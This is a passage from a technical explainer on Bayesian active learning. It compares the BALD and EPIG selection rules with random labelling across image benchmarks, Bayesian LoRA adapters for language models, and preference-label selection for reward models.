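Unlike BALD, which uses no information about the target inputs, EPIG needs a sample of them. The sample doesn't need labels, so it can include private documents that annotators are not allowed to see. If no sample exists but we know how common each class will be, we can draw from the pool and give more weight to images whose predicted class is rarer there than it will be among the targets. Expected error reduction also needs a loss function, and the weighted rules need a judgement about which mistakes are worst.

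BALD is the natural choice when the goal is to learn the parameters themselves, as in many scientific experiments. It can also be useful early on, when a Gaussian process still has to learn its hyperparameters. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG does not account for how a label would help learn those hyperparameters.

If the model's later use is unknown, BALD at least does not require a guess about it. Tan and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of inputs and a correct model whose parameters the labels can identify, BALD eventually finds the true parameters. Under these conditions, its irrelevant choices waste labels but do not prevent the model from learning. EPIG with the pool as its target is often still worth trying, because future inputs may well resemble the pool. The risk with EPIG is that the target sample leaves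 out something important. If the sample contains only inputs like G, EPIG gives D a score of zero, even if the model later receives thousands of inputs like D.

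## Testing a selection rule against random labelling

Whichever score a team uses, active learning is worthwhile only if its savings over random labelling exceed its added expense. This is hard to check on new data because comparing two rules directly means labelling a separate set of examples for each, which uses up the labels that active learning was supposed to save. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, call this the validation paradox. Simulations on datasets that already have labels avoid the problem, but the team has to judge how far the results apply to its own data.

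### A fair comparison

The active run and the random run should differ only in the selection rule, with the same starting labels, network, training settings and validation labels. For example, giving the active run a deep ensemble and the random run a single network would be unfair, because on CIFAR-10 an ensemble was more accurate even with randomly chosen images.

Training settings have a large effect on accuracy. Lüth and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the image augmentation, once per experiment, using the starting labels. Their network reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while an earlier study needed 1,000. Few selection rules save that many labels. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, found two papers whose results for random choice on CIFAR-10 differed by 13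 percentage points under supposedly identical settings. Almost any selection rule will seem better than random choice if the network in the random run is badly trained.

Several runs are necessary because luck can hide or imitate a gain. Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, ran each experiment 50 times and found that, depending on the random seed, an established method could be significantly better or worse than random choice on the same dataset. It helps to pair each active run with a random run that has the same seed and starting labels. But *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that with five pairs, an exact permutation test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if the active run wins every time. With six pairs, the minimum is about 0.03.

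The whole learning curve is more informative than its last point. In the Galaxy Zoo simulation, BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random choice at one stage but had no advantage by the end. A single figure for "labels saved" also depends on the accuracy target, which researchers can choose after seeing the results. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) recommends dividing the area under the active learning curve by the area under the random selection curve, over a stated range of budgets, and publishing both curves so that readers can calculate other summaries.

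A team can also run a rough check on its own data. Suppose it has 2,000 randomly chosen validation labels. It can train one network on 1,000 of them and another on the first 1,000 actively chosen labels, then test both on the remaining 1,000 validation labels. This needs no extra labels, but it compares the two methods at only one training-set size, and a method that does better with 1,000 labels may not do better with more.

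### Counting the costs

The following numbers are invented. Suppose random choice needs 10,000 labels to reach the target accuracy and active learning needs 7,000, in 14 rounds of 500. A label costs $1, one round of training and scoring costs $100, and setting up the labelling loop costs $1,000 in engineer time. Both runs need the same validation labels, so we leave them out.

| | Random | Active |
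|---|---|---|
| Labels | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Training and scoring | $100 | $1,400 |
| Setting up the loop | $0 | $1,000 |
| Total | $10,100 | $9,400 |

Active learning needs 30% fewer labels than random labelling but reduces the total cost by only 7%, or $700. If labels cost 50 cents each, active learning would cost $800 more than random labelling, and the break-even price is about 77 cents per label. Batches of 250 would double the number of rounds and turn the $700 saving into a $700 loss, unless updating the scores more often further reduced the number of labels needed.

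The example assumes that every label takes the same effort. If the chosen examples are harder and take annotators 10% longer, the extra $700 cancels the whole saving. A project should therefore record annotation time as well as the number of labels.

### What image benchmarks found

Gains from active learning often shrink when the network is trained well. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) started with 5,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 2,500 in each of six rounds. Without augmentation, the best of four selection rules beat random choice by 3.2 percentage points. They then added strong augmentation, training on copies of the images altered by crops, flips, blanked-out patches and other changes. Every method improved greatly, and the selection rules came within 0.4 points of one another. On CIFAR-100, some rules did worse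 than random choice.

Mittal and colleagues also tried semi-supervised learning, which trains on the unlabelled images as well as the labelled ones. Their method trained the network to give consistent predictions for altered copies of the same image. With 5,000 randomly chosen labels, it nearly matched ordinary training on 20,000 actively chosen labels. Using the best selection rule instead of random choice added 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, but the same rule struggled to match random choice on CIFAR-100. With only 250 or 500 labels per round, semi-supervised learning with random labels did best on both datasets.

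These experiments did not include BALD, but Munjal and colleagues tested it. They ran each method 25 times on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using five starting sets and five training runs for each set, and found no significant difference between any method and random choice. Better training made far more difference. Random choice reached 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the images labelled when training used augmentation and averaged the network's weights during training, but only 82.6% with twice as many labels when it used neither technique. Two rules did slightly better than random choice on ImageNet, but each had only one run.

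Lüth and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about active learning. They tested BALD, entropy, core-set selection and BADGE on five image collections, with three seeds and three ranges of budgets. BADGE was never worse than random choice, and active learning helped most where some classes were rare, as in skin lesions and traffic-camera images. Semi-supervised learning gave large improvements only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and took about 80 times as long to train. Mittal and colleagues had tested image classification only on those two datasets, which researchers commonly use to develop semi-supervised methods, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Lüth and colleagues acknowledge that their small network and short training may have made semi-supervised learning less effective.

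The studies also differ on rare classes. Munjal and colleagues saw no clear benefit from active learning with unbalanced data, but they made the starting labels unbalanced, using images from CIFAR-100, which is balanced overall. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) varied the imbalance of the pool and of the test set separately, in a task where a network marks which pixels belong to an object. Significant gains over random choice came mostly when the object was rare in the pool, probably because random choice seldom finds rare objects. The balance of the test set hardly mattered.

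Results with pretrained features are mixed. Lüth and colleagues found that networks first trained on the unlabelled images gained less from active learning than networks trained from scratch, and that BALD did worse than random choice on the traffic images. But with the large pretrained models in *Plex* (2022), margin sampling almost always beat random choice. The two studies used different selection rules and different pretraining, so they don't show whether pretrained features help or hurt active learning in general.

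Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested in *BoSS* how much a better selection rule could improve accuracy with pretrained features. They kept the features fixed, retrained the final layer and ran ten trials on each of ten image collections. They also built an "oracle" that uses labels a real project would not have. In each round, it takes 100 candidate batches from ten selection methods, trains on each and keeps the batch that gives the highest test accuracy. On ImageNet, the oracle's gain over random choice was about twice that of the best ordinary rule. The ordinary rules came closer to it on simpler collections such as CIFAR-10. No single rule was best throughout. The oracle chooses batches by their accuracy on the same test images used to evaluate it, so its lead probably overstates what a real rule could achieve.

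The largest test of BALD against random choice is *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025), which trained more than 7,500 networks to outline organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. It covered four datasets, with three budgets for each, and used ensembles of five networks. BALD, PowerBALD and three other uncertainty rules all clearly beat plain random choice. But most of a scan is background, and an annotator can usually find an organ's rough location quickly. When two-thirds of the random patches were aimed at the structures of interest, no uncertainty rule reliably beat random choice. Predictive entropy was the best of the five rules, but it picked a lot of tissue that takes time to outline.

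Better training helped active learning in this study, whereas in the CIFAR experiments it had made selection rules matter less. BALD's final score on kidney scans rose by up to 1.7 points out of 100 when the networks that chose the patches were trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 200, even though the final networks had equal training. Smaller batches also tended to help. PowerBALD was safer than BALD at small budgets, but less random noise in the selection worked better at larger budgets.

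### Scores from an untrained model

In the first round, the model has seen few labels or none, so its uncertainty may be a poor guide to which images are useful. This is the cold-start problem, and its usual sign is an active learning curve that starts below the curve for random labelling. An earlier sign is that two networks trained from different random starts rank the pool very differently.

*Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) argues that a model with few labels learns most from typical examples, and that uncertain examples become useful once it has more labels. The paper's method, TypiClust, groups similar images and picks a typical one from each group. *Bridging Diversity and Uncertainty in Active learning with Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (2024) suggests using TypiClust for about the first 20 labels per class (about 200 labels for ten classes) and then switching to margin sampling.

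A cold start does not always lead to failure. BatchBALD beat random choice on EMNIST even though an untrained network chose its first batch. Lüth and colleagues found that cold-start failures were rarer after careful tuning than earlier studies had reported. With few labels on CIFAR-100, BALD still failed when it used pretrained networks, but it matched random choice once the batch was reduced to 50 images. Choosing the first few examples at random, as Houlsby and colleagues recommended, also provides a sample for estimating how common each class is.

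### Labels that no longer represent the pool

Active learning picks unusual examples, so averages over the labelled set are biased. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5% on the easy 90% of a pool and 50% on the hard 10%. Its error rate on the whole pool is 9.5%, but if half of the labelled examples are hard, its error rate on the labelled set is 27.5%. A team can detect this bias by testing the model on each new batch before training on it, and comparing the result with the error rate on a random sample.

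Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct the bias by giving more weight to examples that the rule was unlikely to pick. If $M$ examples come from a pool of $N$, and the rule picked the $m$th with probability $q_m$ from those that remained, its loss gets the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Under random choice, $q_m=1/(N-m+1)$ and every weight is 1. Suppose we choose 100 examples from 1,000. The first example's weight is 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under random choice, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. For a fixed model, the weighted average loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the population.

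The correction requires every remaining example to have some chance of selection. Always taking the examples with the highest BALD scores breaks this condition, but PowerBALD satisfies it as long as no score is zero, and its formula gives $q_m$. Selecting at random a small fraction of the time also satisfies it.

Correcting the bias during training does not always help. The weights improved linear regression, but neural networks trained with them on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST did about the same or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain that two errors partly cancel, because difficult examples make the average loss look too high while overfitting makes the loss on the training data look too low. These results suggest that the bias can sometimes help a neural network, whereas Mittal and colleagues had speculated that biased selection explains why active learning fails with few labels.

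The weights are more useful for testing a finished model on actively chosen test labels. They don't remove overfitting, so even a weighted training set is not a fair test set. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, found that no existing method reliably estimated performance during active learning without separate evaluation data. A random validation set is therefore worth labelling, even in a project that chooses all its training data actively.

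### Data chosen for another model

Labelled data often stay in use after the model that chose them has been replaced. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained models on data chosen either by the same model or by a different one. They used four text classification datasets and three models: a support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM, which reads a text word by word. Active learning beat random choice in 60.9% of the comparisons when the same model chose the data and trained on them, but in only 37.5% when the models differed.

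Here is the accuracy, in per cent, on customer reviews with a fifth of the pool labelled:

| Model trained | Random data | Data chosen by the CNN | Data chosen by the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 74.1 | 75.3 | 71.3 |
| LSTM | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.0 |
| SVM | 73.6 | 73.5 | 71.7 |

The data selected by the CNN did not hurt the other models, but training on the data selected by the LSTM lowered the CNN's score by nearly three points. Lowell and colleagues call the selection rule in this table BALD, but it counts how many dropout passes disagree with the most common label, so the results may not apply exactly to selection by mutual information. In their tests on finding names in text, actively selected data worked well for models other than the one that selected it.

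Even a change of optimiser can remove a selection rule's advantage over random labelling. Munjal and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 images with one network and trained another on them. With a fifth of the data labelled, one rule did 1.6 points better than random choice under the Adam optimiser but 0.5 points worse under plain stochastic gradient descent.

A dataset chosen by one model may be safer to reuse for training a similar model. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that this kind of transfer generally works reasonably well between pretrained transformer language models, and linked the outcome to how similarly the two models choose examples. A project that expects to change models can therefore have both score the same pool before it buys many labels. If their choices differ widely, adding random examples to each batch makes the dataset less dependent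 on the first model.

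## Text tasks with a fixed set of answers

The BALD formula stays the same when a language model only has to pick a topic for a news story, an option in a multiple-choice question or the better of two replies. If the model has to answer with the letter of the right option, its probabilities for A, B, C and D replace the probabilities for the ten digits. The score is at most 2 bits for four options and 1 bit for two replies.

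Posterior samples are harder to get for large language models than for image classifiers. Each network in a deep ensemble of image classifiers can start from different random weights, but few projects can afford to pretrain a language model with billions of parameters several times. The samples therefore usually come from one pretrained model, and their predictions may be too similar, as can also happen with dropout samples from a single image network.

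### Bayesian versions of LoRA

A distribution over billions of weights is impractical, so many methods use one only for the small matrices that LoRA adds. Suppose $W_0$ is one of the pretrained model's weight matrices, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA keeps it fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, so that the layer uses

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

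The rank $r$ is small. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 8, $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 in total. The added matrices form an adapter. Each posterior sample is the same pretrained model with a different adapter.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* compares several ways of getting these samples. The simplest is to train ten ordinary adapters from different random seeds and treat them as an ensemble. MC dropout needs only one adapter, with a dropout rate of 0.1.

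Laplace-LoRA also trains one ordinary adapter, then applies the Laplace approximation to its weights, giving a normal distribution with covariance

$$\Sigma=(F+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $F$ measures the curvature of the fit, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a prior that pulls the weights towards zero. Even for the adapter of a single matrix, $F$ would have over four billion entries, so the method uses a Kronecker-factored version. It also assumes that small changes in the adapter's weights change the model's outputs linearly. The outputs are then also normally distributed, with covariance $J\Sigma J^\top$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the adapter's weights. We can draw any number of samples from this distribution without running the language model again. These samples are enough for BALD, but BatchBALD and EPIG compare several inputs under the same posterior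 sample, so they would also need the covariances between the outputs for different inputs. In the benchmark, Laplace-LoRA's memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's.

Variational methods learn the distribution during training. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) treats $B$ as an ordinary matrix but gives every entry of $A$ a mean and a spread:

$$W=W_0+B(A_\mu+A_\sigma\odot\varepsilon),$$

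where $\varepsilon$ is a matrix of standard normal noise and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training uses the same kind of variational objective as MC dropout, with a standard normal prior. ScalaBL instead adds noise to a list of only $r$ numbers, $s$, placed between the two matrices:

$$W=W_0+B\,\mathrm{diag}(s_\mu+s_\sigma\odot\varepsilon)\,A.$$

For the matrix above, BLoB learns 32,768 spreads and ScalaBL learns eight. ScalaBL's posterior samples can therefore differ only in how strongly they use each of eight fixed directions.

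Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) adds noise to an adapter that has already been trained. It uses a singular value decomposition to find the directions that $B$ amplifies most, and adds less noise to the part of $A$ that produces output in those directions. A binary search then finds the largest overall noise level that keeps the log loss on a reference dataset within a small tolerance (0.3% in the benchmark). The BALD scores depend on this tolerance, because a looser one allows more noise and so more disagreement.

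All of these methods except Laplace run the whole language model once per posterior sample, so scoring 10,000 questions with ten samples takes 100,000 runs. This was the main bottleneck in the benchmark's active learning test, which therefore scored only 1,000 random questions from the pool in each round.

LoRA itself may also be too limited for some tasks, and a distribution over adapters is of little use if no adapter fits the task well. Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025), in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative texts in Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. They started from versions of BERT, a pretrained model that turns text into features. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning in all four languages, and on the Maltese dataset of 851 texts its score was about half as high.

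### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network gets its posterior samples from an extra random input. In the version that Kubík and colleagues describe, a small network called an epinet sits on top of the language model. If $b(x)$ is the language model's ordinary output for a text $x$ and $r(x)$ is its final layer of features, the combined output is

$$f(x,z)=b(x)+e^{P}(r(x),z)+e^{L}(r(x),z).$$

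The list of numbers $z$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and each draw of $z$ gives one posterior sample. The network $e^P$ has fixed random weights, so its output varies arbitrarily with $z$. The network $e^L$ learns to cancel this variation on the labelled texts, so that the total prediction fits the labels for every likely value of $z$. On unfamiliar texts the cancellation may fail, and the samples then give different predictions.

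To draw 100 posterior samples for a text, an epinet needs one pass through BERT and 100 passes through two tiny networks, so it avoids the bottleneck of Bayesian LoRA. But like a last-layer Laplace approximation, it cannot tell two texts apart if the language model gives them nearly the same features.

An ensemble of small networks on frozen features works in a similar way. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for models of human preferences, describes how to keep the members from becoming too alike. Training penalizes each member for moving away from its own random starting weights, so the members stay different wherever the labels do not force them to agree.

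### Text classification

Siddhant and Lipton published a large-scale study of Bayesian active learning for language tasks in 2018. In *Active Learning for Argument Strength Estimation* (2021), Kees, Fromm and colleagues cite it among work reporting good results from uncertainty-based selection, but their own experiments did not show good results from this approach.

Their task was to decide which of two arguments on the same side of a question is more convincing, for example two arguments against school uniforms. They fine-tuned BERT on 130 random pairs and added 130 per round, stopping before the 27 rounds had used half of the data. Each score came from 20 dropout passes. They tested on three topics from each of two datasets, always leaving the test topic out of training, and ran every combination ten times. The table shows average accuracy in per cent:

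| Rule | UKPConvArg1Strict | IBM-9.1kPairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 | 74.9 |
| Predictive entropy | 73.9 | 74.1 |
| BALD | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Variation ratios | 73.7 | 73.8 |

Random choice did better than the other rules by about one percentage point, and the differences were statistically significant. Kees and colleagues suggest that the other rules picked outliers, such as pairs of nearly equal strength or pairs with very subjective labels, and that the model overfitted its small starting set.

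BALD should avoid pairs on which people would split evenly, but it did no better than predictive entropy, so the dropout samples probably did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty well. There was also little room for improvement, since models trained on all the available labels reached only 76% or 77% on average across topics. Choosing 130 pairs at a time by their separate scores also makes redundant choices more likely. Because the pool never included the test topic, some of what the models learned about the training topics from BALD's choices may have been irrelevant to the test.

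Results on other text datasets are mixed. On AG News, *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* found that PowerBALD clearly beat plain BALD with DistilBERT and MC dropout. But in Hu and Mussmann's tests with a simpler model, PowerBALD only roughly matched random choice.

BALD has not yet shown a clear advantage with epistemic neural networks either. Osband and colleagues proposed using these networks for active learning with language models in 2022. Kubík and colleagues later tried them on sentiment analysis and found very small differences between BALD, entropy and a rule based on the variance of the predictions. In Turkish, changing only the selection rule to BALD gave a best F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall) of 91.15, compared with 91.06 for ordinary fine-tuning. Grouping similar texts before each pass through the data raised it to 91.85. These scores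 are averages of three runs. Ordinary fine-tuning used the full dataset, so the results do not show how BALD compares with labelling the same number of randomly chosen texts.

### The active learning test in Bayesian Adaptation Gym

The active learning test in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* used a much larger model, Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters, which had to pick which of four formulas produced a given plot. The researchers started with labels for ten random questions and added ten more per round, training the adapter from scratch each time. They chose questions by BALD for the Bayesian methods, and by predictive entropy for ordinary LoRA, LoRA with weight decay, and temperature scaling (which adjusts how confident a trained model is).

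All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a better log-likelihood on the test questions than the ordinary methods. ScalaBL did especially well, and the ensemble and TFB also did well. The researchers suspect that ScalaBL's small number of directions prevents overfitting when there are few labels. Four of the benchmark's five authors also developed ScalaBL, so an independent test would be useful.

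This result does not show that BALD chose better questions, because switching from ordinary LoRA to a Bayesian method changed both the model and the selection rule, and the test as described had no runs that labeled randomly chosen questions. A Bayesian model can get a better log-likelihood from the same labels because averaging over posterior samples makes it less overconfident. Overconfidence can have a large effect on log-likelihood. In the benchmark's results for Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, fine-tuning an ordinary adapter on 640 questions raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but worsened the log loss from 1.66 to 2.61.

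A separate experiment without active learning varied the number of Winogrande training questions from 160 to 10,234. The Bayesian methods had better uncertainty estimates when there were few questions, but all the methods became similar as the number grew. So some of the Bayesian methods' advantage in the active learning test would probably have appeared even if the questions to label had been chosen at random.

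The benchmark also includes tasks on which no selection rule could improve accuracy much. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, compared with 67.3% to 96.6% on the plots. A team can check for this by fine-tuning on a few hundred randomly chosen labeled examples before setting up an active learning loop.

### Preference labels for reward models

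Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that one person would need over four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each.

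A reward model gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The usual Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first reply:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2))}}.$$

This is the preference model of Houlsby and colleagues with a logistic curve in place of the normal one, so each comparison is again a yes-or-no label. But these labels are noisy. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) gives typical agreement between labellers as 60% to 75%. Suppose half the posterior samples give one reply a 70% chance of being preferred, and the other half give it a 30% chance. The predictive entropy is 1 bit and the aleatoric term is 0.88 bits, so the comparison's BALD score is only 0.12 bits.

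Gleave and Irving tested active learning on people's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They made an ensemble by copying one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, giving each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuning all its weights. Each copy also trained on a different random half of the data. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one with the highest score, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried scoring comparisons by how uncertain the prediction was, by the variance between the ensemble's probabilities, and by the reward according to a randomly chosen member (Thompson sampling). None of the three methods was significantly better than random choice over five runs.

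Melo and colleagues describe this study as a test of BALD, but the closest rule it used was the variance. When the samples disagree only a little,

$$\mathrm{BALD}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p_\theta]}{2\ln 2\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where $p_\theta$ is one sample's probability for the first reply and $\bar p$ is the average. The two rules therefore rank comparisons in nearly the same order if all the averages are close to 50%. At an average of 90%, BALD gives the same variance 2.8 times as much weight as at 50%.

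To learn why active learning had failed, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, which let them measure each ensemble's real error. The rank correlation between error and variance was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Members that stay close to that model need fewer labels but also disagree less with each other.

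A low correlation may be only part of the explanation, since Paplhám and colleagues later found that a method's ability to locate a model's errors is largely separate from its ability to choose useful examples to label. There may also have been little to gain on this task, because even after training on all 92,858 comparisons, a model of this size agreed with the labellers only 62% of the time.

### BAL-PM

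Melo and colleagues blame redundancy as well as poor uncertainty estimates. The Reddit pool contains several comparisons for most of its roughly 14,000 prompts, and BALD's first batch included some prompts more than ten times. Their method, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), adds a reward for spreading the chosen prompts out. It picks the comparison with the highest value of

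$$\mathrm{BALD}(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\mathrm H(X\cup\{x\}),$$

where $X$ is the set of prompts chosen so far. The second term is the entropy of the prompts' positions in the language model's feature space, which is higher when they cover more of it. It does not depend on any preference labels.

To estimate how much each prompt would add to this entropy, they look at its neighbours. For each prompt $x$, let $D(x)$ be twice the distance to its $k$th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not, and let $n(x)$ be the number of chosen prompts within half of $D(x)$. Leaving out constants, the entropy term becomes

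$$e(x)=\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. A prompt gets a high value if it has few close neighbours and the method has not yet chosen many of them. In principle $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, but small values often worked better, and the experiments used $d=1$, $k=13$ and $\beta=0.01$.

The algorithm then works as follows:

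1. Run the language model once on every prompt and reply, store the features, and compute $D(x)$ for every prompt.
2. Train an ensemble of small networks on the stored features of the labelled comparisons, and compute every BALD score.
3. Add the comparison with the highest $\mathrm{BALD}+\beta e(x)$ to the batch.
4. Increase $n$ by one for every prompt that has the chosen prompt within its range, and repeat step 3 until the batch is full. The BALD scores stay the same.
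5. Collect the labels and return to step 2 with newly initialised networks.

With these settings, choosing one nearby prompt lowers a candidate's score by 0.01, a second by a further 0.005, and a third by 0.0033. These deductions matter because a noisy comparison provides only about 0.1 bits of information. The BALD scores don't account for overlap within the batch, so unlike BatchBALD, BAL-PM can still choose comparisons that provide the same information about people's preferences if their prompts look different.

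Because the language model never runs during the labelling loop, Melo and colleagues could use models with up to 140 billion parameters on a single GPU, though most experiments used one with 7 billion. They chose 320 comparisons per round for 75 rounds and measured the log-likelihood of held-out preferences, averaging over five runs. On Reddit summaries, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice, and 31% to 33% fewer with the larger language models. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool, it needed 68% fewer. After about 24,000 labels, BAL-PM matched a model trained on all 92,858.

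Plain BALD did no better than random choice on the Reddit test, whatever the size of the language model. It beat random choice on the news summaries, but BAL-PM outperformed it as the number of labels grew. BAL-PM also beat PowerBALD and two similar methods that add randomness to the BALD scores.

Removing either term made BAL-PM worse. Without the entropy term, BAL-PM reduces to BALD. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical batch were then distinct, compared with nearly all of them for the full method during most of training. Without the BALD term, it spreads its choices over the prompts but ignores where the reward model lacks information. The entropy term had the most influence early on, before the ensemble had enough labels to estimate uncertainty well, and the BALD term's influence grew later.

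Another test replaced BALD with predictive entropy and kept the term that spreads out the prompts. The results were much worse, which Melo and colleagues attribute to the noise in preference labels. This is stronger evidence for subtracting the aleatoric term than the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, where subtracting it made no difference. It also suggests that BALD can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in text when the posterior samples are good enough, even though it failed with dropout on argument strength.

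The savings may be smaller in a real project. Melo and colleagues used 33,083 labelled validation comparisons to decide when to stop training, more than BAL-PM chose in the whole experiment. They also tuned $\beta$, $k$ and $d$ on held-out labels, although values of $\beta$ ten times larger or smaller still worked well. Part of BAL-PM's advantage over random choice comes from the pool having many comparisons per prompt. The tests did not include the simple alternative of choosing comparisons at random without repeating a prompt until all prompts had been used. The full BAL-PM beat a version without the BALD term, which is similar to this alternative, so BALD probably contributes something. Nonsense prompts could also get high entropy scores if they lie far apart in the feature space.

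### Later work on preference labels

Later studies have mostly looked for better posterior samples or different selection rules. *RewardUQ* found that the size of the pretrained model and how it had been trained mattered most for the quality of a reward model's predictions and uncertainty estimates. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models, and the results suggest that many would have done better starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

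*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes it practical to update the posterior after every comparison. Zhou and Biyik first train a reward model on a small set of labels and record how its weights move. They find a few main directions in these movements, then keep a normal distribution only over positions along those directions. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates this distribution after each label without retraining the network. They choose comparisons with the BALD formula. Their method needed no more labels than four other Bayesian methods, and sometimes fewer, and it ran much faster. The tests used simulated control tasks and small networks, so it is not clear how well a few directions would work for a language model.

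*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead chooses comparisons with a rule from the theory of experimental design. Earlier rules of this type mainly had worst-case guarantees, but the number of labels guaranteed for the new rule depends on how hard the particular problem is.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, question whether uncertain comparisons are the right ones to label at all. For each prompt, they collected replies from 30 language models and chose two for a judge to compare. The judge was a large language model, which scored each reply for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. They used the resulting labels both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a language model directly by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. The table shows the improvement over the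 starting model on a reward-model benchmark and the average over four benchmarks for the fine-tuned model:

| How the two replies were chosen | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Large gap between sampled rewards (DRTS) | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair did about as well as random choice for the reward model, since Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on that benchmark as noise. It did clearly worse for fine-tuning. Their two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select one reply that seems very good and one that seems very bad. The fine-tuned model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen this way than with 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues did not test BAL-PM.

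Unlike BALD, InfoMax estimates the uncertainty of each reply's reward separately, then calculates how much the probability of winning could vary between the most extreme plausible rewards. Suppose four reward models score one reply 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each model scores the first reply 1 point higher and so gives it a 73% chance of winning, which makes the BALD score zero. If InfoMax takes one standard deviation either side of each reply's average, it gets a range from 17% to 97% and treats the pair as very uncertain. BALD might therefore have done better than InfoMax here.

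Even so, BALD would rarely choose the pairs that worked best for fine-tuning. If the average prediction gives one reply a 98% chance of winning, the BALD score cannot exceed 0.14 bits, because the label is almost certain in advance. The pair can still be useful for DPO, which trains the model to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Good evidence supports using BALD with a term that favors varied prompts to choose pairs for a reward model, but for DPO it is probably better to label pairs with a clear difference in quality.

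## Scoring free text with BALD

A reward model predicts which of two replies people prefer, so computing its BALD score requires a sum over only two labels. If annotators write the reply themselves, the label is the whole text. BALD is still defined, because a text can have mutual information with the parameters just as a digit can, but it is much harder to compute.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, far too many to sum over. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) describes the possibilities as a tree that branches at every token. Each text is one path through the tree, but the entropy of the whole process depends on the entire tree.

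A reply's entropy also grows with its length. If every next token has 2 bits of entropy, a reply of ten tokens has 20 bits and a reply of 100 tokens has 200. Ranking prompts by predictive entropy would therefore mostly pick those with long answers.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) states that the mutual information has no tractable estimator for models as large as language models, and mainly uses a measure based on variance instead. That seems too strong if we accept a few posterior samples, such as ten LoRA adapters. The mutual information is also

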